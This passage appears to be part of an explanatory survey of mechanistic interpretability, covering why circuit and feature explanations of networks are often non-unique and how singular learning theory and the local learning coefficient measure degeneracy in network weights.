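| Main task | Copying a word from a repeated sequence | Mary and John |
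| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of inputs | Seven choices in the analysis |
| Circuits compared | 75 | 7,561 |
| Overlap | 37–80% (averages by model) | 4% (median pair) |
| Accuracy of the circuits | 88–96% (averages for the four larger models) | 51–95%, rising with size |
| Agreement on single examples | 78–93% (the four larger models) | 60%, kappa 0.015 |

Low accuracy explains much of the disagreement. A third of Mahale's circuits have only 10 connections, and circuits at the small end of his range are right about half the time. If the choice is between two names, that is no better than guessing, and two sets of random guesses will have a kappa near zero regardless of how the model works. Circuits this inaccurate explain the behaviour too poorly to count as competing explanations of it.

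Mahale's selection rule may have kept circuits that can't do the task alone. More than half of the surviving circuits came from a single metric, comprehensiveness, which normally measures how much the output changes when the circuit is removed. Removing a few connections can change the output a lot even if those connections can't do the task by themselves.

Kappa stayed below 0.05 even for Mahale's largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of examples. These circuits rarely fail, but they fail on different examples. A user who cares only about overall accuracy could treat them as interchangeable, but one who cares about the failures could not.

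Makou and colleagues' agreement figures do not settle the matter either, because circuits with accuracies of 88–96% would agree on about 79–92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated, which is close to the observed range of 78–93%. Their case rests on the transfer tests and the interventions in the full models, which are much harder to explain away.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Makou and colleagues give good reason not to infer different mechanisms from different sets of connections when the circuits all come from one method and all perform well. They do not show that every method would produce such circuits. When they tried EAP-IG, a faster search that ranks connections by gradients, its circuits gave the right answer on only 2–15% of examples in the four larger models at the circuit sizes found with ACDC. Mahale's circuits come from this family of faster methods.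 His result shows, for one model and one task, that a claim about where GPT-2 small does something can depend on the analyst's settings. It is not evidence that GPT-2 small has thousands of ways to find the name.

### Noise, permissive criteria and redundancy

Many explanations can fit one network because the search is noisy, the criteria are permissive, or the network itself is redundant. More data would reduce the noise, and stricter criteria would rule out more explanations, but neither would remove the network's redundancy.

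*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample. A typical search scores each connection on many inputs, averages the scores and keeps the connections that pass a cut-off. Méloux and colleagues first computed the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on each input separately. The standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean, so a connection with an average effect of 1 might have an effect of 0.5 on one sentence and 1.5 on another. With edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

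Averages of such variable scores change with the sample, so connections near the cut-off enter or leave the circuit. Across three models and three tasks, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets at random from the original examples, with repetition, and searched for a circuit on each. The circuits overlapped by 56% on average, compared with about 80% when the prompts were newly generated or paraphrased. A dataset drawn with repetition contains only about 63% of the original examples, which may partly explain why these circuits were less stable.

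Changing the settings had a larger effect. On a task where the model must give a later year than the one in the prompt, six of seven settings produced circuits for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that disagreed with the full model on 19–20% of inputs. One of these six overlapped by only 8.6% with the most typical circuit. Some overlaps were equally low on the Mary and John task, but every circuit there disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs, so those overlaps compare circuits that all failed to reproduce the model's behavior.

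Méloux and colleagues note that such instability does not prove that several explanations are equally good, because better estimates might reduce it. Makou and colleagues' experiment has a clear case of noise, in which 87–93% of the connections that seemed specific to one frequency band appeared in only one of three samples from that band.

Méloux and colleagues checked every candidate, so the counts for the XOR networks contain no search noise. The neuron that can pass for either NAND or NOR does so because the criterion is permissive. Its activation has three levels, but the criterion requires only two and allows either way of merging them. Requiring an interpretation to account for all three levels would end the ambiguity.

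Many circuits can also pass a faithfulness test, for a different reason. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* proves that if connections contribute roughly additively to the output, several circuits with little overlap will be faithful to the same behaviour, because there are far more sets of connections than distinguishable outputs. For example, 20 connections that each contribute between 0 and 1 form 184,756 different sets of ten, whose totals all lie between 0 and 10. If we divide that range into 1,000 steps of 0.01, each step contains about 185 sets on average. A model that prefers its answer by a margin of more than 0.01 will give the same answer for every set in a step, so a test that compares only answers can't separate these circuits, however much data it uses.

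Backup heads are the best evidence that language models contain real redundancy. In the logic networks, the number of explanations fell as the workload grew, which also suggests redundancy. The number rose with width, but this is harder to interpret because a wider network has both more spare neurons and more candidate explanations for a permissive test to accept.

Makou and colleagues say that their results directly support noise and non-unique circuits but are only consistent with redundancy in the models. One of their checks limits how much redundancy there can be. When they ablated a circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to less than 0.5% for the other six. The connections outside a circuit therefore cannot do the copying alone, so any alternative routes must share some connections with the circuit, probably those of the core.

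Testing whether such routes exist would require ablating the connections unique to each of two circuits for the same task, first separately and then together. If the connections form alternative routes, either route should suffice, like either input to an OR gate, so only the joint ablation should do much harm. If they are only noise from the search, even the joint ablation should do little harm.

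## Why features and variables can be placed in more than one way

Describing a circuit in terms of heads or neurons assumes those units, but an explanation can also use directions in activation space or features learned by a second network. Suppose two neurons have activations 3 and 1. We can describe the layer's state by these two numbers or by their sum and difference, 4 and 2. Each pair determines the other, and the next layer could compute the same thing from either, so we cannot tell from the network's function which pair holds the variables of the computation.

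### A map that fits any algorithm

Causal abstraction is the usual formal standard for claiming that a network carries out an algorithm. It requires a mapping from network states to the algorithm's variables under which interventions on both have matching effects. Méloux and colleagues found 159 such mappings for one tiny network while assigning variables only to whole neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is more flexible. It passes a layer's activations through an invertible function, the alignment map, and treats the resulting coordinates as the units. The researcher replaces some coordinates with those from another input, reverses the map and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts the map so that the outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible.

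Researchers usually allow only linear maps, in effect rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always give different activations.
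3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof builds a lookup table into the map. Suppose a network computes XOR, and we number its inputs (A, B) from 1 to 4 in the order (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1). Let the map send a layer's activations on input n to the point (n, n). Either coordinate then identifies the input, so we can treat the first one as holding the value of A OR B, which is 0 for input 1 and 1 for the others.

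Without an intervention, reversing the map restores the original activations and the network answers correctly. Swapping the first coordinate creates a mixed point such as (4, 1), which no input produces. We can map that point back to any activation not already taken, so we pick one that makes the network output what the algorithm predicts.

For the recipe (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B), the point (4, 1) inserts an OR value of 1 into the run on (0, 0), so the output should be 1. For the recipe (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A), we let the first coordinate hold A AND NOT B. The same point then inserts a 0, so the output should be 0. Because there are only twelve mixed points, we can write one map that satisfies the first recipe perfectly and another that satisfies the second, both for the same network.

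Some of the assumptions can fail. For example, a ReLU layer can lose information, and some language models cannot produce every token. However, Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely keep all information about the input, if we ignore rounding.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. In one task, a small perceptron received four vectors and had to determine whether the first two were equal, whether the last two were equal, and whether these two answers agreed. With linear maps, an algorithm that first computes both equalities fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse. With non-linear maps, the fit was close to perfect in every layer, which removed the apparent evidence about where the network stores the two equalities.

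They also tested the Mary and John task on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using an algorithm with one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. Only the two largest models learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models of every size with random weights. In an intervened run, the map can steer the network to an activation that happens to produce the right answer, even if the network has not learned to compute it.

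The experiments did not confirm the theorem for every algorithm. On the equality task, an algorithm that copies the first vector into a variable stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small to find the fit, since the information seemed to be present.

### What a restriction can rest on

Requiring the map to be linear rules out the lookup table, and some evidence supports this requirement. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's, while the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot justify the intuition formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so it too may have learned part of the task.

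Some variables may also be represented non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, and that some recurrent networks store sequences non-linearly. A circle in a two-dimensional subspace is still compatible with looser versions of the linear hypothesis. The dilemma in their paper's title is that a researcher who insists on linear maps could miss a non-linear variable, but one who allows any map could find it anywhere.

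Testing the map on unfamiliar data may be a better safeguard. A lookup table has no rule for inputs outside it, and the learned map had low accuracy when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing. But the maps did work on new examples of the kind they had been trained on, so the result depends on how different the test data are. Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing how to restrict the map case by case, or reporting how accuracy changes with the map's complexity.

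### A direction that activates a dormant pathway

Even a single direction, the simplest linear unit, can be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a small example in which a network turns an input x into three hidden activations and then an output:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The output is always x, and the signal travels through h₃. The first unit varies with x, but the output doesn't depend on it, so it is disconnected. The second unit could change the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. We now run the network on x = 1 and patch in activations from x = 5.

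| What is patched | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along (1, 1, 0) sets the sum h₁ + h₂ to its value in the other run, 5, and leaves the difference h₁ − h₂ at 1, so h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2. The variation in the disconnected unit has activated the dormant one, which adds 4 to the output. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that this direction carries x, although replacing the full values of both units has no effect.

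Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. Heads in layers 7 and 8 send a signal about which name came first, and the name movers read it from the residual stream. Patching a direction that DAS found in the layer 8 MLP lowered the model's margin for the right name by 46.7% but changed the preferred name in only 4.2% of cases. Patching the whole MLP raised the margin by 8%. At least three quarters of the input dimensions of the MLP's output matrix don't affect its output, and removing the part of the direction in those dimensions reduced the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%.

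A direction found with DAS in the residual stream passed the same checks. Patching it lowered the margin by 140.7%, enough on average to reverse the preference. After removing the part of the direction that does not affect the name movers, patching lowered the margin by 127.5%. Patching the whole stream lowered it by 123.6%.

The problem also affects attempts to locate facts. Makelov and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 XL's MLPs that could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even though patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect. They link this to a puzzle about model editing, where a small change to one layer's weights can rewrite a fact, possibly by opening a dormant pathway, even if other evidence suggests the fact is stored elsewhere.

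### Whether the effect is an illusion

We can also describe the example differently. The first two units contribute 2h₂ to the output, and

2h₂ = (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂).

On every normal input, both brackets equal x and cancel. In one description, one unit carries x but affects nothing, and another could affect the output but stays at zero. In the other description, two directions both carry x and have opposite effects. Patching (1, 1, 0) changes one bracket without the other. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and show that if we rotate the axes of the whole hidden layer, the "illusory" direction takes the role of h₃ and the other two axes become a disconnected and dormant pair.

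For real models they prefer the first description. By their argument, nearly every MLP between two communicating components should have a misleading direction, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs contained strong signals that cancel almost exactly. They also found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so such a direction can exist whatever the MLP has learned. This is their best evidence, but it assumes that the MLP is a meaningful unit, which they defend on the grounds that heads and MLPs tend to do different kinds of work.

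According to Sutter and colleagues' summary, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating an intervention, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality. The direction is a cause if a cause is anything that would change the output when altered, but not if a cause has to make a difference in states that the network actually reaches.

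*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) uses the effect of patching the whole state at the same place as its reference. By that standard, the network itself does not produce the misleading direction's effect. The paper also points out that the validated direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than patching the whole stream (140.7% against 123.6%), so a gap between the two measurements is not enough to show that a direction is illusory. Checking for abnormally large changes would not show this either, because patching along a direction never moves the activations further than the natural difference between the two runs. In the example, patching along the direction changes h₁ and h₂ by 2 each, a distance of 2.8, whereas patching both units completely moves the activations a distance of 4.

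### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

DAS looks for a variable that the researcher has already named. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a list of candidate features from the activations alone. It is a small network that rebuilds each activation vector as a sum,

activation ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant vector, each d is a learned direction and each f is its strength on the current input. Training favours accurate sums in which most strengths are zero. It does this either with a penalty on the total strength (the L1 penalty) or by keeping only the k largest strengths (TopK). Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary, and they interpret each entry by looking at the inputs that activate it. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons, in the hope that each will stand for a single concept.

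Training the SAE again should recover these entries if they are the model's own units, but changing only the random seed that sets its initial weights recovers only some of them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 entries, trained on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. Features also differed across seeds in several layers of three language models, though SAEs with the L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

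The other 70% need not be wrong. If a model has more features than the dictionary has entries, two dictionaries could each list a different selection of real ones. Leask and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Some entries from a large dictionary improved the reconstruction when added to a smaller one, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. But they found that entries in large dictionaries often break down into more general ones. For example, a feature for Einstein split into features that included "scientist" and "Germany". A bigger dictionary may therefore list combinations instead of smaller parts.

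The preference for sparse sums can cause this by itself. Suppose a network represents red, blue, square and circle along four perpendicular directions, and every input is one colour and one shape, always at strength 1. A dictionary of these four directions uses two entries per input, with a total strength of 2. A dictionary of "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle" also has four entries but uses only one per input, with a strength of √2, about 1.41. Both reconstruct every activation exactly, but the L1 penalty is lower for the second, even if later layers use colour and shape separately.

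### Consistency and identifiability

One response is to make the dictionaries more stable. In 2025, Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs for vision models. These require every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activations, so that the random starting point matters less. But a stable dictionary need not contain the network's own units. In the example of colours and shapes, every successful run with the L1 penalty would find the same four combinations.

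A reconstruction score cannot replace comparing features across seeds. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

A proof of identifiability requires conditions on the data. Suppose that the strengths of colour and shape vary independently, so that a faint red can occur with a strong square. A single "red square" direction can then no longer reproduce all red squares. If reconstruction must be exact, with four entries in total and at most two per input, only the original directions work, apart from their order and scale. Each of the four combinations fills a plane and needs two entries in that plane. With only four entries, each must lie in two of the planes, and only the original four directions do.

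Real activations meet such conditions only approximately, if at all. The number of features is unknown, reconstruction is imperfect, and some concepts nearly always occur together. The argument also relies only on the statistics of the activations, so even if it identified the directions that generated them, a further experiment would be needed to show that later layers use those directions.

### When noise narrows the choice

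The activations are also partly arbitrary, because networks with the same function can represent their inputs differently. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) find that two linear networks, each with two layers of weights, can compute the same function with dissimilar representations, or different functions with similar representations.

Suppose a network must output 1 for "cat" and "dog" and 0 for "car". It has two hidden units, and its output is the first unit's activation plus zero times the second's.

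| Input | Network A | Network B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 5) | 1 |
| Dog | (1, 0) | (1, −5) | 1 |
| Car | (0, 0) | (0, 5) | 0 |

Two networks can compute the same function with different hidden representations. Suppose that cats and dogs have identical representations in network A, while in network B the cat is at a distance of 1 from the car and 10 from the dog. A researcher who inferred from these distances that B groups cats with cars would be wrong about how the network uses those representations. It is also easy to construct networks that have the same representations but compute different functions, since changing the output weights on A's hidden layer changes its function without changing its representations.

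Braun and colleagues show that requiring a network to be robust to noise in its weights removes much of this freedom. If the second unit's output weight drifts from 0 to 0.1, network B's output changes by 0.5 on every input, while network A's does not change. A network that must be robust to such noise cannot have large activations that its task doesn't need, so its representations have to be specific to the task.

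Braun and colleagues also simulated nonlinear networks, but their exact analysis covers only linear ones, and their results do not show that ordinary training makes a language model robust in this way. The analysis offers an explanation for why separately trained networks, or a network and a brain, might represent things alike. Both may have to meet a requirement beyond computing the same function, such as tolerating noise.

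## How singular learning theory measures degeneracy

Counting the directions in which a network's weights can move without changing the loss gives only a rough measure of parameter degeneracy. Moving the weights in some other directions raises the loss, but only very slowly, and lines of equally good weights can cross. Singular learning theory accounts for these cases in a single number, which can be a fraction. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory with students and collaborators over about twenty years. It describes Bayesian learning, in which the learner keeps a probability distribution over all settings of the weights and updates it as data arrive. Ordinary training works differently, and critics doubt that the theory applies to it.

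### Regular and singular models

The theory treats a network with weights w as a statistical model, which gives each possible output y a probability p(y|x, w) for an input x. The data come from a target distribution q. The gap between the two is

K(w) = average of log [q(y|x) / p(y|x, w)],

where the average is over data from the target. K is zero if the model matches the target exactly and positive otherwise. If the model predicts a number with Gaussian noise of variance 1, K is half the mean squared difference between the network's output and the target's. The expected loss L(w) differs from K(w) only by a constant, so the two have the same minima.

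Classical statistics assumes that different weights always give different distributions and that the Fisher information matrix, I, is invertible everywhere. A model that meets both conditions is regular, and any other model is singular. Near a perfect fit, a small change Δ in the weights gives K ≈ ½ ΔᵀIΔ. In a regular model, the learner's distribution narrows to a bell-shaped peak around the best weights as data accumulate, and the inverse of I gives the peak's width in each direction.

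The network y = a × b × x fails both conditions. Suppose the target is y = 6x and x² averages 1. At a = 2 and b = 3, the Fisher matrix has the rows (9, 6) and (6, 4). Its determinant is 9 × 4 − 6 × 6 = 0, so it has no inverse. Multiplying the matrix by (2, −3) gives zero, and this direction runs along the curve of perfect solutions. A small step in that direction, to a = 2.02 and b = 2.97, changes the product only from 6 to 5.9994. The learner's distribution is therefore a ridge along the curve and never becomes bell-shaped. Every ReLU network is singular for a similar reason, since its units can be rescaled.

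### How fast the good weights run out

Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near a minimum w* whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. Watanabe found that as ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it from a coefficient that Watanabe had defined for the whole space of weights. If m is 1, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ extra bits to specify weights that are twice as good. A lower λ means more degeneracy.

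Four simple loss functions show how this works.

| K near the minimum | Weights within the tolerance | Volume in proportion to | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + … + w_d² | A ball of radius √ε | ε^(d/2) | d/2 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | A strip around the line u = −v | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| u⁴ | An interval from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4) | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 |
| u²v² | A cross around both axes | ε^(1/2) log(1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 |

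The first is a regular model with d weights, for which λ is always d/2. The second is the network y = (a + b) × x, where u and v are the deviations of a and b from a perfect solution. Its two weights affect the output only through their sum, so λ is 1/2, the same as for a regular model with one weight.

In the third, no direction is exactly free, but the loss rises slowly. With a tolerance of 0.0001, u can be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, whereas a loss of u² would limit it to between −0.01 and 0.01.

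The fourth is y = a × b × x with a target of zero. Weights are within the tolerance if |uv| is below √ε. In the square where u and v run from −1 to 1, every v qualifies if |u| is below √ε, and otherwise |v| must be below √ε/|u|. Adding these up gives an area of

4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε).

For ε = 0.0001 this is 0.22, compared with 0.04 for a strip around one axis alone. At the crossing, either weight can change freely while the other stays at zero, but they cannot both change at once. Daniel Murfet, one of Lau's co-authors, told Filan in the interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that "symmetry" is therefore not enough to describe what the theory studies.

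For more complicated losses, mathematicians look for new coordinates in which K is, at least locally, a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) × u₂^(2k₂) × …. The change of coordinates multiplies volume by a factor that contains each coordinate raised to some power h. Then λ is the smallest value of (h + 1)/(2k) over all the coordinates, and m is the number of coordinates that give that value. For example, if K = u² + v², substituting u = r and v = rs gives K = r²(1 + s²) and a volume factor of r. So h and k are both 1 for the coordinate r, and λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which is half the number of weights, as expected. A theorem of Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that suitable coordinates exist, but finding them for a realistic network is very hard.

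Any smooth, reversible change in how we write the weights multiplies small volumes by a bounded factor, which changes c but not λ. The ReLU network that looked ten thousand times sharper after rescaling therefore still has λ = 1/2.

### One function, two values

Weights that compute the same function can have different values of λ. For example, if the network is f(x) = a × b² × x and the target is zero, then K is proportional to a²b⁴, and any weights with a = 0 or b = 0 fit perfectly.

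Near a = 0, b = 1, the factor b⁴ is close to 1 and K behaves like a², so λ = 1/2. Near a = 1, b = 0, K behaves like b⁴, so λ = 1/4. The networks at these two points both output zero for every input, but the second has many more near-perfect neighbours, so a Bayesian learner with enough data will put most of its probability near b = 0.

The example also shows why counting free directions is not enough to find λ. At a = 1, b = 0, only a can change without changing the output, which leaves one constrained weight and would give λ = 1/2. But the output does not respond to either weight to first order, so every entry of the Fisher matrix is zero. Counting from that matrix alone would treat both weights as free and give λ = 0. The true value is 1/4.

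A value of λ measures how much degeneracy there is at a location in weight space but doesn't identify what kind. The loss functions (u + v)² and u²v² both have λ = 1/2, although the first comes from two parts that can replace each other and the second from two parts that are both needed.

### Accuracy against complexity

After seeing n examples, a Bayesian learner gives a region of weights a probability in proportion to the integral of exp(−nL_n(w)) over that region, weighted by its initial beliefs. L_n is the average loss on the n examples. The free energy F of the region is minus the logarithm of this integral, so a lower free energy means a higher probability. For a region around a minimum w*,

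F ≈ nL_n(w*) + λ log n,

plus smaller terms. The second part comes from the volume law. With n examples, the weights that fit about as well as w* are roughly those within 1/n of its loss. Their volume is about n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of that is λ log n.

In a regular model, λ is d/2 everywhere, so the second term is the same for all solutions and does not affect which one is favoured. In a singular model, λ can differ between solutions, and a single network may have both a simple solution with a low λ and a more accurate one with a high λ. The first term grows in proportion to n and the second in proportion to log n, so the learner may favour the simple solution when n is small but must favour the accurate one once n is large enough.

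Suppose the accurate solution has a loss lower by 0.01 and a λ higher by 50. The two are level when

0.01 × n = 50 × log n,

which happens at about n = 54,500. With 10,000 examples, the accurate solution gains 100 from its lower loss but pays 460 for its complexity, so the learner almost certainly holds the simple one. With 100,000 examples it gains 1,000 and pays 576. The change is abrupt. Around the tipping point, every additional thousand examples multiply the odds in favour of the accurate solution by nearly 9,000.

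The formula leaves out terms that do not grow with n. If these favoured the simple solution by 100, the switch would come about 11,000 examples later. Murfet similarly told Filan that the formula gives reason to expect such jumps, but that terms nobody has calculated could prevent them in a real system, so whether they occur is an empirical question.

The coefficient also determines how well a Bayesian learner predicts new data. When the model can represent the target, the expected prediction error, measured in the same way as K, is approximately λ/n for large n, where λ here is the lowest value among the perfect solutions. With λ = 50 and 10,000 examples, the error is about 0.005. A regular model with a million weights would have λ = 500,000, but a singular model of the same size can have a far smaller λ. This is one reason singular models can generalise despite having many more weights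 than examples.

### Estimating λ by sampling

Nobody can calculate λ analytically for a large trained network, so Lau and colleagues devised a way to estimate it. Their method measures how much the loss rises when the weights vary near their trained values.

1. Define a local posterior, a probability distribution over weights in proportion to exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The first term favours low loss. The second keeps the weights close to the trained setting w*, and γ sets how strongly. The factor β is 1/log n, which makes the distribution broader than an ordinary posterior.
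2. Draw samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Starting at w*, each step changes the weights by (η/2) × [−nβ × gradient of the loss on a small batch + γ(w* − w)], plus random noise of variance η in every direction. The step size is η.
3. Discard the early samples, average the loss over the rest, and compute

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss − loss at w*).

With 100,000 examples, nβ is about 8,690. If the loss at w* is 0.50 and the samples average 0.51, the estimate is 87.

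The third step works because of the volume law. If the volume of weights with an excess loss below e grows as e^λ, the average excess loss under the distribution is λ/(nβ), ignoring the pull towards w*. Multiplying by nβ gives λ. A direction in which the loss rises as u² contributes 1/2 to λ, one in which it rises as u⁴ contributes 1/4, and a free direction contributes nothing. The value of β comes from Watanabe, who showed that it makes the average of nL_n agree with the free energy in its two largest terms.

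Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important of the settings the researcher has to choose. A step size that is too small keeps the sampler too close to w*, so the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or make the weights diverge. They also advise running the sampler until the loss is completely flat, since even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate.

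The pull γ needs a compromise. When it is weak, the sampler may wander to a region with a lower loss than w* and return a negative estimate, which makes no sense as an exponent. When it is strong, it hides the shape of the loss. Take a direction in which the loss rises as ½hu². Its contribution is

½ × nβh / (nβh + γ).

This is close to 1/2 if nβh is much larger than γ, but only 1/4 if the two are equal. The estimate therefore depends partly on how far the researcher lets the sampler move. Lau and colleagues recommend values of γ between 1 and 10. They conjecture that the estimate converges to the true λ under suitable conditions on γ, but have not proved it.

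### Checks against known values

Deep linear networks allow a direct test because Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for the learning coefficient, λ, of any such network. These networks multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinearity between them, so they compute only linear functions, but their weights are highly degenerate. For example, a chain of 100 single weights, y = w₁ × w₂ × … × w₁₀₀ × x, has λ = 1/2 when the target is zero, whereas a regular model with 100 weights would have λ = 50.

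For example, a network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs has 200 weights, so a regular model of this size would have λ = 100. If the target is an invertible linear map, Aoyagi's formula gives 50, because only the 100 entries of the product matrix affect the output. If the target is zero, the formula gives 37.5, because this simpler target leaves the weights more freedom to vary without changing the output.

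Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with this formula for 545 randomly built networks of about 1,000 to 100 million parameters. The estimates were accurate at all sizes, whether the sampler started from weights known to be optimal or from weights found by training. This is good evidence that the sampler works with very large numbers of weights, but weaker evidence that it works on nonlinear networks, especially since its recommended settings come largely from experience with linear ones. The formula gives the lowest λ among all perfect solutions, while the sampler estimated λ at one of them. Lau and colleagues expect, but do not know, that the difference is small.

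In *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, Kurumadani (2026) proves upper bounds on the local learning coefficient for nonlinear networks with one hidden layer and an analytic activation function, meaning one that a power series describes around every point. Tanh is analytic but ReLU is not.

In a tanh network with one input, one output, three hidden units and no biases, a target of zero makes all three units spare. The three input weights give a total of 3 to divide among the powers in the series for tanh, which are 1, 3, 5 and so on, starting with the smallest. Each power counts as one if it is fully covered and as a fraction if it is partly covered, and the three output weights limit the count to three. The first power uses 1, and the remaining 2 covers two thirds of the second, so the count is 5/3. The bound on λ is half the count, or 5/6.

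Each hidden unit that the target needs adds half the number of its weights to the bound. If the target needs one tanh unit, Kurumadani's results give a bound of 1.5, and if it needs all three, the bound is 3, half the number of weights in the network. For networks with one input, the bounds agree with the known exact values. With more inputs, they can be too high. For the linear network with a target of zero, the same rule gives 50, while the exact value is 37.5.

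### Simple for the network or simple in itself

The best-known criticism of the theory is an online essay by Skalse (2023), *My criticism of singular learning theory*. Skalse mainly questions whether λ explains why networks generalise from limited data, and describes a learner with 15 parameters that computes polynomials. The learner meets all the theory's assumptions but favours a function that looks less plausible than a simpler alternative. Whether low-λ solutions are simple in any ordinary sense depends on how the weights map to functions, and the theory places almost no restrictions on that map.

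Lau and colleagues, Murfet among them, accept this point and give a starker example of their own:

f(x, w) = w⁸ × f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) × f₂(x),

where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a table of random values. The single weight w runs from 0 to 1. If f₁ is the target, λ is 1/2, but if f₂ is the target, it is only 1/16, because w⁸ hardly changes near zero. The random table is the simpler function for this model. They conclude that λ measures how hard a function is for a particular model to implement, and that a bias towards low λ would not by itself explain why networks learn simple functions.

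Skalse expects low λ to go with simplicity in real neural networks, but thinks that showing this requires further assumptions. One reply to his essay suggests a possible assumption, that a small network generated the data. A larger network that learns the data then has spare units, which lower λ. The tanh bounds follow this pattern, rising from 5/6 to 3 as the target needs more units. For mechanistic explanation, a fall in λ therefore indicates more freedom in the weights, and only indirectly a simpler algorithm.

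### Training is not Bayesian sampling

Developers train a network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it, rather than drawing its weights from a posterior. SGD repeatedly moves the weights a small step down the gradient of the loss on a random batch of data. Murfet told Filan that nobody has rigorously justified applying conclusions about the posterior to SGD.

SGD resembles Langevin sampling because the choice of batches adds noise to each step. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out the usual assumptions under which SGD approximates a tempered posterior, one that is flatter or sharper than the standard posterior. The steps and batches must be small, and the noise must vary slowly across parameter space and be equally strong in all directions.

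That last assumption is doubtful for singular models. In y = a × b × x, every example's gradient is a multiple of (b, a). At a = 2 and b = 3 this is (3, 2), which is perpendicular to the free direction (2, −3). The noise from batches therefore moves the weights across the valley of good solutions but hardly along it. The Langevin sampler adds noise in both directions, so it can reach parts of the valley that SGD would reach slowly, if ever.

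Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, account for such obstacles by modelling the later part of training as diffusion through a porous material. They derive that SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior, adjusted for which weights it can reach, and report supporting experiments on several models and datasets. An earlier version (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) stated this result for SGD in general, but the later abstract limits it to plain SGD and adds that a steady state may not exist. The result does not cover adaptive methods such as Adam, which developers usually use to train language models.

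*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies how singularities affect SGD and Langevin dynamics when the dataset is fixed and the learning rate is small. This setting is closer to actual training than Bayesian learning is. However, the analysis concerns sets of exact minima, and non-analytic activations such as ReLU would need a separate theory.

Lau and colleagues used SGD to train ResNet18, an image classifier, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. This is evidence that SGD reaches more degenerate solutions under some settings than others, and that λ can differ between solutions with the same training loss. However, the result is a correlation across a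 few settings of one architecture, and only comparisons between runs are meaningful because the true values of λ are unknown.

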